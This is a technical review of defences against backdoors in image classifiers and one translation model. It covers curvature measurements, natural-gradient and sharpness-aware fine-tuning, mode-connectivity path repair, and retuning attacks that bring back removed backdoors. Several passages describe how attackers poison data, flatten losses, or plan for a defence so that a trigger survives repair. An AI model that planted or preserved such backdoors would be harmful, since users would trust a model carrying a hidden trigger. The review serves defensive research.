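The thirtyfold gap between the benign and the backdoored model opens late in training. The two kinds of model look alike at first and separate after about 100 passes through the data, when clean accuracy and ASR have nearly levelled off.

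The repaired model's eigenvalue of 2.74 is about a seventh of the benign model's, yet its clean accuracy is eleven points lower. If low curvature marked a healthy model, the repaired model should be healthier than one that was never attacked. Karim and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to the backdoored model's accuracy, which limits how accurate a repaired model can be. That explains the lower accuracy, but not why the curvature falls so far below the benign value.

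High confidence flattens cross-entropy locally, so it could produce the same numbers. Long training on 500 images tends to make a model very confident in its predictions on those images. If the images used to compute the eigenvalue overlap with those used for the repair, a low value may reflect memorisation. The natural-gradient repair changed only the 5,120 weights of the last layer, yet the largest eigenvalue over the whole network fell from 616.3 to 2.74. Scaling up the last layer's scores would have some of this effect without changing what the earlier layers compute.

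The eigenvalues also fall into two groups with none in between. Across the four attacks, every model with an eigenvalue above 400 had an ASR above 93%, and every repaired model with an eigenvalue below 6 had an ASR of about 5% or less. Long fine-tuning on clean data lowered both the eigenvalue and the ASR. This correlation across two clusters would look the same whether flattening removed the backdoor or moving the weights a long way caused both the flattening and the removal.

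### Which loss the eigenvalues describe

Karim and colleagues write that they computed the loss on the clean training set. If so, their eigenvalues are curvatures of the clean loss. With an eigenvalue of 573.8, a displacement of length 0.1 in the direction of greatest curvature raises that loss by $\tfrac12\times 573.8\times 0.1^2\approx 2.9$, which would ruin the model's performance on ordinary images. The eigenvalue does not determine how the same displacement changes the trigger response, so it is not a direct measure of the backdoor's persistence.

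A year later, most of the same group published a second repair with more analysis. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, print the same eigenvalues for the same four backdoored models, down to the last digit, but describe the data differently. In their appendix the loss covers all the training images with their true labels, including the triggered ones. The triggered part of it is

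$$L_{\text{true}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\Delta),y)\big],$$

which differs from the backdoor loss in its label: a triggered picture of a dog counts as an error unless the model answers "dog".

This change matters more than it may seem to. Take the two-class model again, with a margin $m$ between the score for the attacker's label and the score for the true one, and let the attacker's label have probability $q$. The backdoor loss on a triggered image is $\log(1+e^{-m})$ and the true-label loss is $\log(1+e^{m})$. Along any line in weight space, with primes on $m$ for derivatives along the line, the chain rule gives their curvatures as

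$$q(1-q)\,(m')^2-(1-q)\,m''\qquad\text{and}\qquad q(1-q)\,(m')^2+q\,m''.$$

The first terms are equal. In the second terms, $m''$ measures how the margin curves as the weights move. At $q=99.9\%$ it enters the backdoor loss with a factor of 0.001 and the true-label loss with a factor of 0.999, so a backdoor can be flat in its own loss and sharp in the true-label loss. The model is also not at a minimum of the true-label loss, since each triggered image contributes a loss of about 6.9 and a steep slope, so such an eigenvalue does not measure the sharpness of a minimum.

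If the clean-data description is correct, learning a backdoor changes the clean loss in a way that a defender could look for without knowing the trigger. If the true-label description is correct, the defender cannot reproduce the measurement. A large gap would also be unsurprising, because the backdoored model misclassifies the triggered images and the benign model does not. According to the 2024 appendix, the Hessian for CIFAR-10 came from a single batch of 200 images. If a tenth of them carried the trigger, the result would have depended mainly on twenty images.

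Karim and colleagues also offer a theorem. They assume that, as the weights move, the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most $L_c$ on clean images and $L_b$ on triggered images, and they argue that $L_c<L_b$. They consider a small change to the few weights that respond most to the trigger. After this change, the model ignores the trigger and recognises the object in the picture, so the gradient of the true-label loss on triggered images drops from large to small, while the gradient on clean images hardly changes.

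The argument assumes that a small change to a few weights switches the backdoor off, which is in doubt for a backdoor that survives repair. The constants also bound the highest curvature anywhere in weight space, not the curvature at the weights where training stopped. The theorem reasonably explains why an easily removed backdoor would look sharp, but I would not expect it to identify which backdoors are easy to remove.

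The pattern holds beyond one network. The 2024 paper plots it for five deeper architectures with BadNets on CIFAR-10, and for a larger network trained on twelve ImageNet classes with five attacks. These results are all raw eigenvalues and traces, so the objection that rescaling layers changes curvature without changing behaviour still applies.

### Natural-gradient fine-tuning

The 2023 repair, natural gradient fine-tuning (NGF), changes only the last layer, the one that turns the network's internal features into class scores. Ordinary gradient descent fails there, as the table shows. NGF replaces the ordinary step with

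$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,F^{-1}\nabla L,\qquad F=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log p(y\mid x,\theta)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x,\theta)^\top\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, computed on clean images. An ordinary gradient step is the steepest way down per unit of change in the weights. A natural-gradient step is the steepest way down per unit of change in the model's predicted probabilities. Multiplying by $F^{-1}$ lengthens the step in directions to which the predictions are insensitive and shortens it in sensitive ones.

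With the earlier layers frozen, cross-entropy is a convex function of the last layer's weights, so it has no bad local minima. Karim and colleagues therefore can't be right, as stated, that ordinary gradient descent fails because a single layer is a shallow network and shallow networks trap gradient descent in bad local minima. Slow progress fits the data better. When they ran ordinary gradient descent on the last layer for 2,500 passes instead of 100, the ASR fell to 7.13% for Blend and 0.26% for SIG (a faint striped pattern), but was still 82.34% for BadNets and 86.18% for Trojan.

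The natural gradient avoids the slowdown almost by construction. Suppose there is one weight, and every clean image gives it the same gradient $g$. The Fisher information is then $g^2$, and the step is proportional to $g/g^2=1/g$. A gradient of 0.01 moves the weight by $0.01\alpha$ under ordinary descent and by $100\alpha$ under this rule. NGF therefore takes large steps just where plain fine-tuning stalls, in a model whose clean gradients are already tiny. On this reading, the repair works by travelling a long way along directions in which the clean loss is flat. D3 pursues the same end by a more direct route. (With 500 images and 5,120 weights, $F$ as written has no inverse, so anyone reproducing the method needs to add a small multiple of the identity matrix or something similar.)

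Long steps endanger clean accuracy, so NGF adds a penalty:

$$L_p=L_{\text{clean}}+\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_i \bar F_{i}\,(\theta_i-\bar\theta_i)^2 .$$

Here $\bar\theta$ is the backdoored model's last layer, $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\bar F_i$ is the Fisher information of weight $i$, measured once at the start on clean images. The penalty for changing a weight is large if the weight matters to clean predictions and nearly zero if it does not. This method comes from research on catastrophic forgetting. Here it helps preserve clean classification but does not protect the trigger response, because $\bar F$ is measured without triggered images. The penalty raised clean accuracy by a little under one percentage point in most cases, for example from 87.65% to 88.32% for BadNets.

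Across 13 attacks on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training data, NGF lowered ASR by an average of 95.01 points and clean accuracy by 3.33. Plain fine-tuning of all layers lowered them by 92.61 and 6.03 points. Both methods did worst against an attack that uses a combination of ordinary features as its trigger, where NGF lowered ASR from 93.20% to 24.60%. Against BadNets, NGF reduced ASR to 6.91% with as few as 50 clean images, leaving clean accuracy at 86.82%.

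The advantage over plain fine-tuning is thus mostly in clean accuracy and running time (38 seconds against 78). Plain fine-tuning of every layer removed the backdoor nearly as well in these experiments.

### Penalising curvature through the Fisher trace

The 2024 repair, Fisher information guided purification (FIP), aims at flatness explicitly. Ideally it would minimise the clean loss plus the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, but computing that eigenvalue at every training step costs too much. Karim and colleagues replace it in two moves. The largest eigenvalue is no greater than the trace, provided that none of the eigenvalues is very negative, and the trace of the Hessian is approximately the trace of $F$. The objective becomes

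$$L_{\text{clean}}+\eta_F\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)+\frac{\eta_r}{2}\sum_i \bar F_i(\theta_i-\bar\theta_i)^2 .$$

The trace of $F$ is the squared length of the gradient on a single example, averaged over the examples. The penalty therefore pushes the model towards weights where the gradient on each clean image is small. The last term protects clean accuracy in the same way as in NGF, but applies to the whole network.

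A faster version trains far fewer parameters by factoring each layer's weight matrix into singular vectors and singular values, then freezing the vectors and training the values. In one example, a layer with 819,200 weights has 256 singular values.

On 14 attacks against CIFAR-10, the fast version cut ASR by 95.86 points on average and clean accuracy by 2.28. Karim and colleagues also tested it on English-to-German machine translation, where trigger words such as "bb" made the model produce an attacker's output. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference text, fell from 99.2 to 3.0 on triggered inputs and from 27.0 to 26.6 on ordinary sentences.

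They also report the share of triggered images that the repaired model assigns to their true class, which most papers leave out. A model can have an ASR of zero and still get every triggered image wrong. For BadNets this share was 86.82% after FIP and 84.74% after plain fine-tuning. For SIG it was only about 55% and 53%, although both repairs had pushed the ASR close to zero.

Karim and colleagues ran the fast version without the flatness term, $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$, on eight attacks. Mean ASR fell from nearly 100% to 4.6% without the term, and to 1.5% with it. Clean accuracy was about 0.4 points higher without it. Fine-tuning the singular values on clean data therefore accounted for around 95 points of the reduction, and the curvature penalty for the last three. That is a real gain if it repeats, but it is poor support for the idea that flattening the loss is what removes the backdoor.

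The 2024 tables list exactly the same largest eigenvalues, traces and ASRs for FIP, on all four attacks above, as the 2023 tables list for NGF, although the two methods change different weights with different objectives. At least one set of values probably does not describe the method it is listed under. For adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) on ImageNet with BadNets, the 2023 paper reports an ASR of 43.31% after repair and the 2024 paper reports 6.97%, although the backdoored model has the same starting figures in both. The 2024 clean accuracies for ANP on five ImageNet attacks also match, to the second decimal, those that the 2023 paper lists for plain fine-tuning. Some of this may be a copying error and some may reflect new settings, but in either case the rankings of rival repairs in these two papers deserve little weight.

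### Fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimization

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, reached a similar repair from a different observation. They fine-tuned a PreActResNet18 model with a Blend backdoor on 5% of the clean training data for 100 passes. Clean accuracy fell from 93.44% to 92.48%, and the ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. They then examined what fine-tuning had changed in the last convolutional layer, which has 512 neurons.

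Plain fine-tuning barely changed the norm of each neuron's weights (their overall size). The gradients at the start of fine-tuning were small for every neuron, presumably because the model already fitted the clean images. Zhu and colleagues also ranked the neurons by how much their activation changed when the trigger was added to an image. The neurons that responded most strongly received no larger gradients than the rest, so plain fine-tuning did not target them, but they did tend to have large weight norms.

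FT-SAM, their repair, uses this correlation. It fine-tunes on clean data with the adaptive form of SAM, whose perturbation is

$$\hat\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{T_w^2\,\nabla L_{\text{clean}}(w)}{\lVert T_w\,\nabla L_{\text{clean}}(w)\rVert},$$

with $T_w$ the diagonal matrix of absolute weights. Because $T_w$ appears squared, the perturbation of a weight grows with the square of its size. If two weights have values 2 and 0.1 and equal gradients, plain SAM perturbs them equally, while the adaptive form moves the larger one 400 times as far. The perturbation thus falls hardest on large weights, where the backdoor tends to be, and the defender needs no triggered image to aim it.

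Norms fell throughout the layer after the repair, most of all in the neurons that started with the largest norms. Gradients during FT-SAM were also larger for the neurons most tied to the trigger.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | ASR before | ASR, plain fine-tuning | ASR, FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target class | 93.79% | 1.70% | 1.63% |
| Blend | 97.71% | 82.22% | 4.91% |
| Low-frequency (a smooth pattern) | 99.06% | 93.89% | 3.81% |
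| Sample-specific (a different trigger per image) | 97.07% | 90.04% | 2.80% |
| Trojan | 99.99% | 35.50% | 4.12% |
| Mean of ten attacks | 95.71% | 38.81% | 2.47% |

Mean clean accuracy was 92.10% after FT-SAM, slightly above the backdoored models' 91.24%. Two attacks had left their models with accuracies around 84%, and clean fine-tuning recovered several points in those models. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, FT-SAM reduced the mean ASR to 1.16%, compared with 41.76% for plain fine-tuning, but clean accuracy fell by about four points.

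Flatness may not explain these results, because another feature of SAM would produce them too. SAM computes its gradient at perturbed weights, where the clean loss is higher and the gradient is not close to zero, so the model keeps moving where plain fine-tuning stalls. Zhu and colleagues found that a smaller perturbation radius could leave part of the backdoor in place, which is consistent with both explanations. Comparing FT-SAM with a plain repair that moves the weights equally far would help distinguish them.

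The plain fine-tuning results in the two lines of work point towards displacement. Both used CIFAR-10, PreActResNet18, 10% poisoning, 1% of the clean data for fine-tuning, a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 passes. For Blend, Karim and colleagues found an ASR of 4.77% and a 6.5-point drop in clean accuracy, while Zhu and colleagues found an ASR of 87.98% and a 1.4-point drop. For Trojan, the ASRs were 3.78% and 99.70%. The larger loss of accuracy suggests that Karim and colleagues' fine-tuning changed the model much more. The shared settings do not explain why, but differences in batch size, momentum or weight decay might.

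SAM added little where plain fine-tuning had already moved the model far enough. Karim and colleagues found that fine-tuning all layers left a BadNets ASR of 3.91% with SAM and 4.87% without it. Results for plain fine-tuning can also vary considerably from run to run. In Zhu and colleagues' Trojan tests, it left an ASR of 99.70% with 1% of the data, 35.50% with 5% and 99.61% with 10%, a pattern that the amount of data does not explain.

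### Flattening as a defence and as an attack

NGF, FIP and FT-SAM flatten the clean loss around the repaired model, whereas an attacker would flatten the backdoor loss before handing the model over. Flattening can therefore remove a backdoor or preserve it, depending on which loss is flattened, even if the defender and the attacker both use SAM.

Karim and colleagues tested an attacker who knows their defence, but this attacker flattens the loss in the same way the defence does, by adding the penalty on the Hessian's largest eigenvalue to ordinary BadNets training. As the penalty's weight rose from 0 to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, the ASR before any repair fell from 100% to 95.87%, 87.74% and 76.04%. They conclude that a smoother loss makes a backdoor harder to insert. If the Hessian in this penalty covered triggered images with their true labels, as their appendix describes, the result follows almost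 directly, because the penalty then works against the behaviour the attacker is training.

After the repair, the ASRs for the same four settings were in the reverse order, at 1.86%, 3.61%, 5.37% and 6.95%. The flattest attack was the weakest before the repair but kept the largest share of its original success, about 9% against 2% for the ordinary attack. Clean accuracy after the repair also fell, from 89.32% to 85.73%. The differences in ASR are small, and none of these backdoors would be much use to an attacker. Still, the differences are in the direction one would expect if a flatter start made removal harder, and FT-SAM does fail against some backdoors that attackers trained with SAM.

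### Directional sharpness as a test for backdoors

An auditor looking for backdoored models can't count on them being sharper than benign ones. Tan and colleagues found that ordinary sharpness misses some backdoored models, which is hard to reconcile with a thirtyfold gap in Hessian eigenvalues. Both findings could be true, because they studied different models and measured the worst rise in training loss within a small radius rather than the Hessian.

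They also analyse their own measure, directional sharpness, in which $s_t$ is the sharpness after perturbation $t$. Under standard assumptions, they show that a model that starts near a stable minimum satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[s_t^2]\le \bar\kappa_\rho\, C\, L_D(w_0)\quad\text{for all }t,$$

where $L_D(w_0)$ is the training loss at the start and the other two factors are constants. Sharpness that grows exponentially from step to step therefore indicates that the model did not start near such a minimum. Evidence from SAM training suggests that perturbations computed on the full dataset, instead of on small batches, are much less effective.

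The theory covers training deviations that leave low gradient coherence, meaning that the gradients of individual examples point in conflicting directions. An ordinary backdoor plausibly does this, because it trains the model to give different labels to images that differ only by a small patch. It is less clear that every backdoor does. If an attacker's model fits both clean and patched images and sits in a region where both losses are flat, it starts near a stable minimum and should pass. The measure also flags overfitted models, so an auditor can infer from a high reading that something went wrong in training, but not that the model has a backdoor.

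Tan and colleagues report that the test runs four times faster than measuring test accuracy. They also report that a model's owner can prove the resulting value to an outsider without revealing the training data, which takes about 89 minutes for VGG-11, an 11-layer network. The proof refers to a fixed, authenticated dataset, and their threat model excludes owners who can choose or forge that dataset. This is a serious gap for backdoors, because attackers usually plant them by poisoning the data.

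### What random noise shows

The noise experiment by Zhao and colleagues looks like direct evidence against backdoors lying in sharp regions. On CIFAR-10, adding Gaussian noise to the weights cut clean accuracy to 21% but left the attack success rate at 97%. If the backdoor lay in a sharp region, noise that did so much damage to the ordinary task should have damaged the backdoor too.

However, a noisy model that gives every image the target label has an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 10%, although its backdoor has not survived. The reported figures could come from a model close to this one. If the reported model still classifies every target-class image correctly, those images supply 10 of its 21 points of accuracy, and it gets only about 12% of the other images right. If all its mistakes on those other images go to the target, 88% of them receive the attacker's label without the trigger,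 and the trigger adds 9 points. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong labels, only about 10% receive that label without the trigger, and the trigger adds 87 points.

Poisoning gives some reason to suspect a collapse onto the target class. When an attacker relabels 10% of the training images, the target's share of all labels rises from 10% to 19%, and a damaged network may default to the most common label. But on SVHN the same kind of noise reduced the ASR to 51%, so noise does not always make the model assign images to the target. An experimenter could settle this by counting how many untriggered images of other classes the noisy model assigns to the target. It would also help to add the same noise to a benign model, and to increase the noise in small steps, since survival at a clean accuracy of 85% would mean much more than survival at 21%.

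Fine-tuning on 50 clean images left one of Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models with 46% clean accuracy and 2.8% ASR. It harmed the model less than noise did and removed the backdoor more thoroughly, so general harm to the network can't explain the loss of the backdoor. The direction of the change must matter, unless the high ASR under noise came mostly from the network collapsing. The contrast disappears on SVHN, where ASR was 51% after noise and 63% after fine-tuning on 250 images.

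The eigenvalues at the start of this section fit the CIFAR-10 result, if they do describe the clean loss. The trace for the BadNets model was 6,625.8. By the formula for random noise, a standard deviation of 0.03 in every weight would raise that model's clean loss by about 3. For the repaired model, with a trace of 16.94, the rise would be under 0.01. (The quadratic approximation is crude at such distances, and Zhao and colleagues used a different network.) Random noise would then break the ordinary task first and leave the trigger working, the opposite of what would happen if the backdoor lay in a sharp minimum. Clean fine-tuning could still remove the backdoor, because it follows directions that random noise almost never takes.

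## Repairing a model along a low-loss path between two sets of weights

Fine-tuning may stop before the weights have moved far enough to disrupt the model's response to the trigger. Path repair instead trains a curve between two sets of weights and picks a model from between its endpoints.

### Mode connectivity

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found that a simple curve can often join two independently trained networks with low loss at every point along it. This property is called mode connectivity, where a mode is a low point of the loss. The straight line between two such networks usually crosses a region of high loss, so the curve has to bend, and its shape is found by training.

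The usual choice is a quadratic Bézier curve. Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the weights of the two models and $c$ a third set of weights of the same shape, the control point. Then

$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2\,\theta_A+2t(1-t)\,c+t^2\,\theta_B,\qquad 0\le t\le 1 .$$

The curve starts at $\theta_A$, ends at $\theta_B$ and bends towards $c$ without normally passing through it. Each value of $t$ gives a complete network. Training lowers the average loss over a random point on the curve,

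$$L_{\text{path}}(c)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim U(0,1)}\big[L(\phi(t))\big],$$

and changes only $c$.

1. Set $c$ to the midpoint of $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$.
2. Draw $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and compute the weights $\phi(t)$.
3. Compute the loss of that network on a batch of data, and its gradient $g$ in the network's weights.
4. By the chain rule, the gradient for the control point is $2t(1-t)\,g$. Take a step on $c$ and return to step 2.

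The factor $2t(1-t)$ is largest at $t=0.5$ and zero at the ends, so batches with $t$ near 0 or 1 barely move the control point $c$. Averaging the loss evenly over the length of the curve would be more natural than averaging it over $t$, but the length depends on $c$, which makes the gradient hard to compute.

Writing $b$ for the difference between the control point and the midpoint shows how the curve differs from straight-line interpolation:

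$$\phi(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_A+t\,\theta_B+2t(1-t)\,b .$$

The first two terms give the straight line, and training starts there because $b$ is initially zero. Under the two-weight loss from the discussion of rescaling, $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$, the models $(3,\tfrac13)$ and $(\tfrac13,3)$ both have zero loss, but the point halfway between them, $(\tfrac53,\tfrac53)$, has a loss of 1.58. With the control point at $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, the curved path passes through $(1,1)$ and its loss stays below 0.007 throughout.

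### Connecting two backdoored models with clean data

Zhao and colleagues consider a user who has a little clean data and two models that may both carry a backdoor. To test this case, they trained two networks on the same poisoned data, in which 10% of the images carried a corner patch and the label of class 1. They then trained a Bézier curve between the two networks for 100 passes over clean images only, and evaluated the models along it on 5,000 other test images.

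On CIFAR-10 with VGG, a 16-layer network, the models at both ends of the path had an ASR of at least 98%, but most models between $t=0.1$ and $t=0.9$ had an ASR close to zero. When the repair used 2,500 clean images, the model at $t=0.1$ had an ASR of 1.1% and a clean accuracy of 88%, slightly above the 85% and 87% of the two end models. The table compares path repair with plain fine-tuning on the same images.

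| Data and network | Clean images | Point kept | Clean accuracy, path / fine-tuning | ASR, path / fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 2,500 | $t=0.1$ | 88% / 84% | 1.1% / 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 250 | $t=0.1$ | 77% / 74% | 3.3% / 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 2,500 | $t=0.2$ | 87% / 85% | 0.6% / 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 250 | $t=0.2$ | 77% / 83% | 2.3% / 20% |
| SVHN, ResNet | 2,500 | $t=0.2$ | 96% / 96% | 2.5% / 14% |
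| SVHN, ResNet | 250 | $t=0.2$ | 89% / 89% | 4.3% / 63% |
| SVHN, VGG | 2,500 | $t=0.7$ | 95% / 93% | 2% / 11% |
| SVHN, VGG | 250 | $t=0.7$ | 87% / 89% | 9% / 30% |

The advantage of path repair over fine-tuning varies by setting. On CIFAR-10 with VGG, fine-tuning already removes the backdoor, and path repair only preserves somewhat more clean accuracy. On SVHN with few images, path repair removes most of the backdoor, while fine-tuning leaves most of it in place. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet and 250 images, path repair removes much more of the backdoor than fine-tuning, but clean accuracy is six points lower.

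The value of $t$ chosen for the repaired model also varies, from 0.1 to 0.7. Defenders can measure clean accuracy along the curve but not ASR, so they have to guess which $t$ to use. The choice matters little when nearly the whole interior of the curve has lost the backdoor, as in the first row, but it matters a great deal when only part of the interior has.

Most users have only one suspect model, so Zhao and colleagues propose fine-tuning a copy and connecting the original to it. In their CIFAR-10 test, fine-tuning on 2,000 clean images for 100 passes had already removed the backdoor from the copy, so the curve ran from a backdoored model to a repaired one. With 250 images used to train the curve, the ASR reached zero by $t=0.25$, but clean accuracy there was lower than the fine-tuned copy's. Since the copy was the better model, this experiment gives little reason to train a curve. In the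 harder case, the backdoor survives fine-tuning, the copy stays close to the original, and both ends of the curve still respond to the trigger.

### Why the interior loses the backdoor

A path between two backdoored models passes through models without a backdoor. The two ends are fixed and the path loss contains only clean images, so training does not reinforce the trigger response at the points in between. Those points also start out badly damaged, because two networks trained separately may use different units for the same job, and averaging their weights mixes unrelated units. Training on clean images then restores performance on the ordinary task but leaves the trigger response broken.

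Even a model near one end has moved a long way. The displacement of the point at $t=0.1$ is

$$\phi(0.1)-\theta_A=0.18\,(c-\theta_A)+0.01\,(\theta_B-\theta_A),$$

so the control point determines almost all of it. The control point starts halfway to an independently trained network, which puts $\phi(0.1)$ a tenth of the way there before any training. A few passes of fine-tuning at a small learning rate would seldom go so far.

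Zhao and colleagues give two kinds of evidence for their explanation. First, random changes to the weights did not produce repaired models in their noise experiments. Second, they compared input gradients (how the loss responds to each pixel) between models on the curve and the models at its ends. Gradients stayed similar along the curve for clean images but diverged for triggered ones. This confirms that the interior models treat triggered images differently, which the ASR already showed, but it does not explain why. The argument linking gradients to behaviour also assumes that each image's loss stays constant along the curve, which is plainly false for triggered images.

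Away from the ends of the path, the error on triggered images, measured against their true labels, followed much the same trend as the error on clean images. The ASR is therefore low because the models recognise the object despite the patch, not because they give some other wrong answer.

### An attacker who expects path repair

An attacker who supplies both models can prepare the path between them. Zhao and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with VGG. The attacker trains two backdoored models, then trains a curve between them on poisoned data, updating the end models as well as the control point. The attack failed on fewer than 5% of triggered images at every point on the finished curve. The attacker gives the defender only the two end models, and the defender trains a new curve between them on clean data.

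The repair still worked, though over less of the curve. Most models were free of the backdoor between $t=0.25$ and $t=0.75$, compared with 0.1 to 0.9 before. With 2,500 clean images, the model at $t=0.27$ had 90% clean accuracy and an ASR of 3.8%. Plain fine-tuning gave 88% and 4.1%, so this attacker's backdoor was not hard to remove even without the path.

The experiment also shows that two backdoored models can be connected by some curves along which the backdoor works everywhere and by others along which it disappears. The region where clean loss is low is larger than the region where both clean loss and backdoor loss are low, and the data used to train the curve determine which region it runs through.

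The attacker in this test kept the backdoor loss low along a single curve, which gives little indication of the loss in other directions. The defender starts from a fresh control point and follows the clean gradient away from that curve. The attack did not try to flatten the backdoor loss in all directions around each end of the curve, for example with SAM, or simulate the defender's clean training. The test used one trigger, one dataset and one network, and covered only the two-model case. The result supports path repair against this attacker but does not show how well it works against one who aims for flatness.

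### Models that rely on different cues

A backdoored model responds to the trigger and a clean one does not, so the two rely on different cues. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) study whether simple low-loss paths join such models. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' predictions unaffected. Their main result is that two models use dissimilar mechanisms if no straight low-loss path joins them. They use this result to show that ordinary fine-tuning can fail to stop a model from relying on a spurious cue. Such a cue predicts the label in the training data for the wrong reason, and a trigger is an extreme case.

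A straight low-loss line between two models does not prove that they rely on the same cues. For example, the clean loss stayed flat along the BadNets line that Pham and colleagues plotted, while the backdoor disappeared.

Plotting only the clean loss between a suspect model and its repaired version does not show a defender whether the repair worked. Evaluating triggered images along the same path makes the plot informative, and can reveal more than the attack success rate (ASR) of the final model.

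### Repaired models that regain the backdoor

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested how easily a backdoor returns in models that looked repaired. Their Retuning Attack trains the repaired model for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of them poisoned. On CIFAR-10, they used five poisoned images for BadNets, one for Blend, ten for a trigger that differs from image to image, and two for an attack that leaves the poisoned images' labels correct. They kept these numbers small because, with ten BadNets images, even a model that had never had a backdoor began to learn one, and the test would no longer distinguish a returning backdoor from a new one.

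Min and colleagues tested five repairs. ANP and FT-SAM appeared earlier. FST (feature shift tuning) fine-tunes on clean data while pushing the last layer's weights away from their original values. I-BAU trains the model against perturbations that act like triggers. BTI reconstructs a likely trigger, then trains on images that carry it, with their correct labels. For reference, they also tested exact purification, which does the same with the real trigger, something no real defender could do. The table gives averages over the four attacks on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 network and 5% poisoning. The last row shows Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), the repair they propose.

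| Model | ASR after the repair | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| BTI | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| PAM | 2.2% | 4.6% |

Judged by ASR, all five ordinary repairs would count as successes. Yet the repaired models all recovered the backdoor from at most ten poisoned images, while the control model, which had never been backdoored, stayed below 3% ASR on average. Sha and colleagues had seen something similar when they retrained a repaired model on poisoned data, but this test is sharper because it uses so few images and includes a clean control.

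Retuning needs access to the weights, which an attacker usually loses once the defender has the model. Min and colleagues therefore also trained a small network to add a faint perturbation to each image, so that the repaired model's output on the perturbed image matches the retuned model's output on the original. On triggered images this raised the ASR of repaired models by 66 points on average, while clean images perturbed in the same way mostly kept their labels. Fitting the perturbations still requires a retuned model. Perturbations fitted to one repair method reached an average ASR of only 32.1% on models repaired by a different method, which is a fairer estimate of what an attacker could do without knowing the defence.

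### How far a repair moves along the line

To find out why exact purification held up, Min and colleagues measured the ASR along the straight line from the backdoored model ($t=0$) to each repaired one ($t=1$). For exact purification, the ASR stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored model contributed more than 80% of the interpolated weights ($t<0.2$). For the other repairs, it had already climbed above 20% at some point below $t=0.5$. They conclude that these repairs stop too close to the backdoored model, so a small change can return the weights to a backdoored state.

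Along the line from the backdoored model to the repaired one, the backdoor error simply rises, as it must after any successful repair. Min and colleagues also read the plots as showing two separate loss basins with a barrier between them, but a barrier normally means a stretch of the line with higher loss than either end. The lines between exact purification and each of the other repaired models are more informative. The backdoor error stayed high all along them, so in that respect the repaired models share one region and differ in how close they are to its edge.

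The word "close" also needs some caution, because $t$ is a fraction of each model's own displacement. If exact purification moved the weights twice as far as FT-SAM, its model at $t=0.4$ would be as far from the backdoored model as FT-SAM's at $t=0.8$. The plots show what fraction of its displacement each repair could undo and still suppress the trigger. Comparing actual distances would also require the length of each displacement.

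### Path-Aware Minimization

PAM tries to build this margin into the repair. At each step it moves a distance $\rho$ from the current weights back towards the backdoored model, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the current weights. Its objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\!\left(f_{\theta+\rho\,v}(x),\,y\right)\right],\qquad v=\frac{\theta_{\text{bd}}-\theta}{\lVert\theta_{\text{bd}}-\theta\rVert} .$$

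The procedure has the same form as SAM, except that the perturbation points toward the backdoored model rather than toward higher loss. At the first step, $\theta$ equals $\theta_{\text{bd}}$ and $v$ is undefined, so an implementation needs a separate rule for that step. If training succeeds, the model suppresses the trigger both at its own weights and at a distance $\rho$ back along the line to the backdoored model, and restoring the backdoor along that line requires a move longer than $\rho$.

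The data for this objective include correctly labeled images with a trigger that BTI reconstructed. Unlike fine-tuning or path repair, PAM therefore needs more than clean data, and it depends on the reconstructed trigger bearing some resemblance to the real one. Because PAM and BTI both train on reconstructed triggers, comparing them in the table comes close to isolating the effect of the step along the line. Retuning brought the ASR to 92.1% for BTI and 4.6% for PAM.

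Clean accuracy fell by about two points on CIFAR-10, from 94.57% to 92.68%, and by nearly five points on Tiny ImageNet, from 73.10% to 68.23%. Protection was also weaker on Tiny ImageNet, where the ASR after retuning was 7.81% for BadNets and 14.26% for the trigger that varies with the image. Min and colleagues write that the average ASR after retuning stayed below 4.5% on all three of their datasets, but it was 7.48% on Tiny ImageNet according to their own figures.

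The defender must also choose the radius $\rho$. Min and colleagues used 0.5 for two of the CIFAR-10 attacks and 0.9 for the other two, but a defender who does not know the attack could not match the radius to it. They report that results vary little above 0.3, and they suggest choosing $\rho$ so that clean accuracy stays above a preset level such as 92%. A larger radius raised the error along the line and lowered clean accuracy slightly, so a defender can measure the drop in clean accuracy while increasing $\rho$, but not the benefit against the backdoor.

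### Connecting a model to a reordered copy of itself

When path repair starts from a single model, its success depends on how far the fine-tuned copy has moved from the original. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where the repair fails. For a PreActResNet18 model with a trigger that differs from image to image, backdoor loss stayed low along the entire curve between the model and its slightly fine-tuned copy. The paper's method replaces the fine-tuned copy with one that is far away in weight space but computes exactly the same function.

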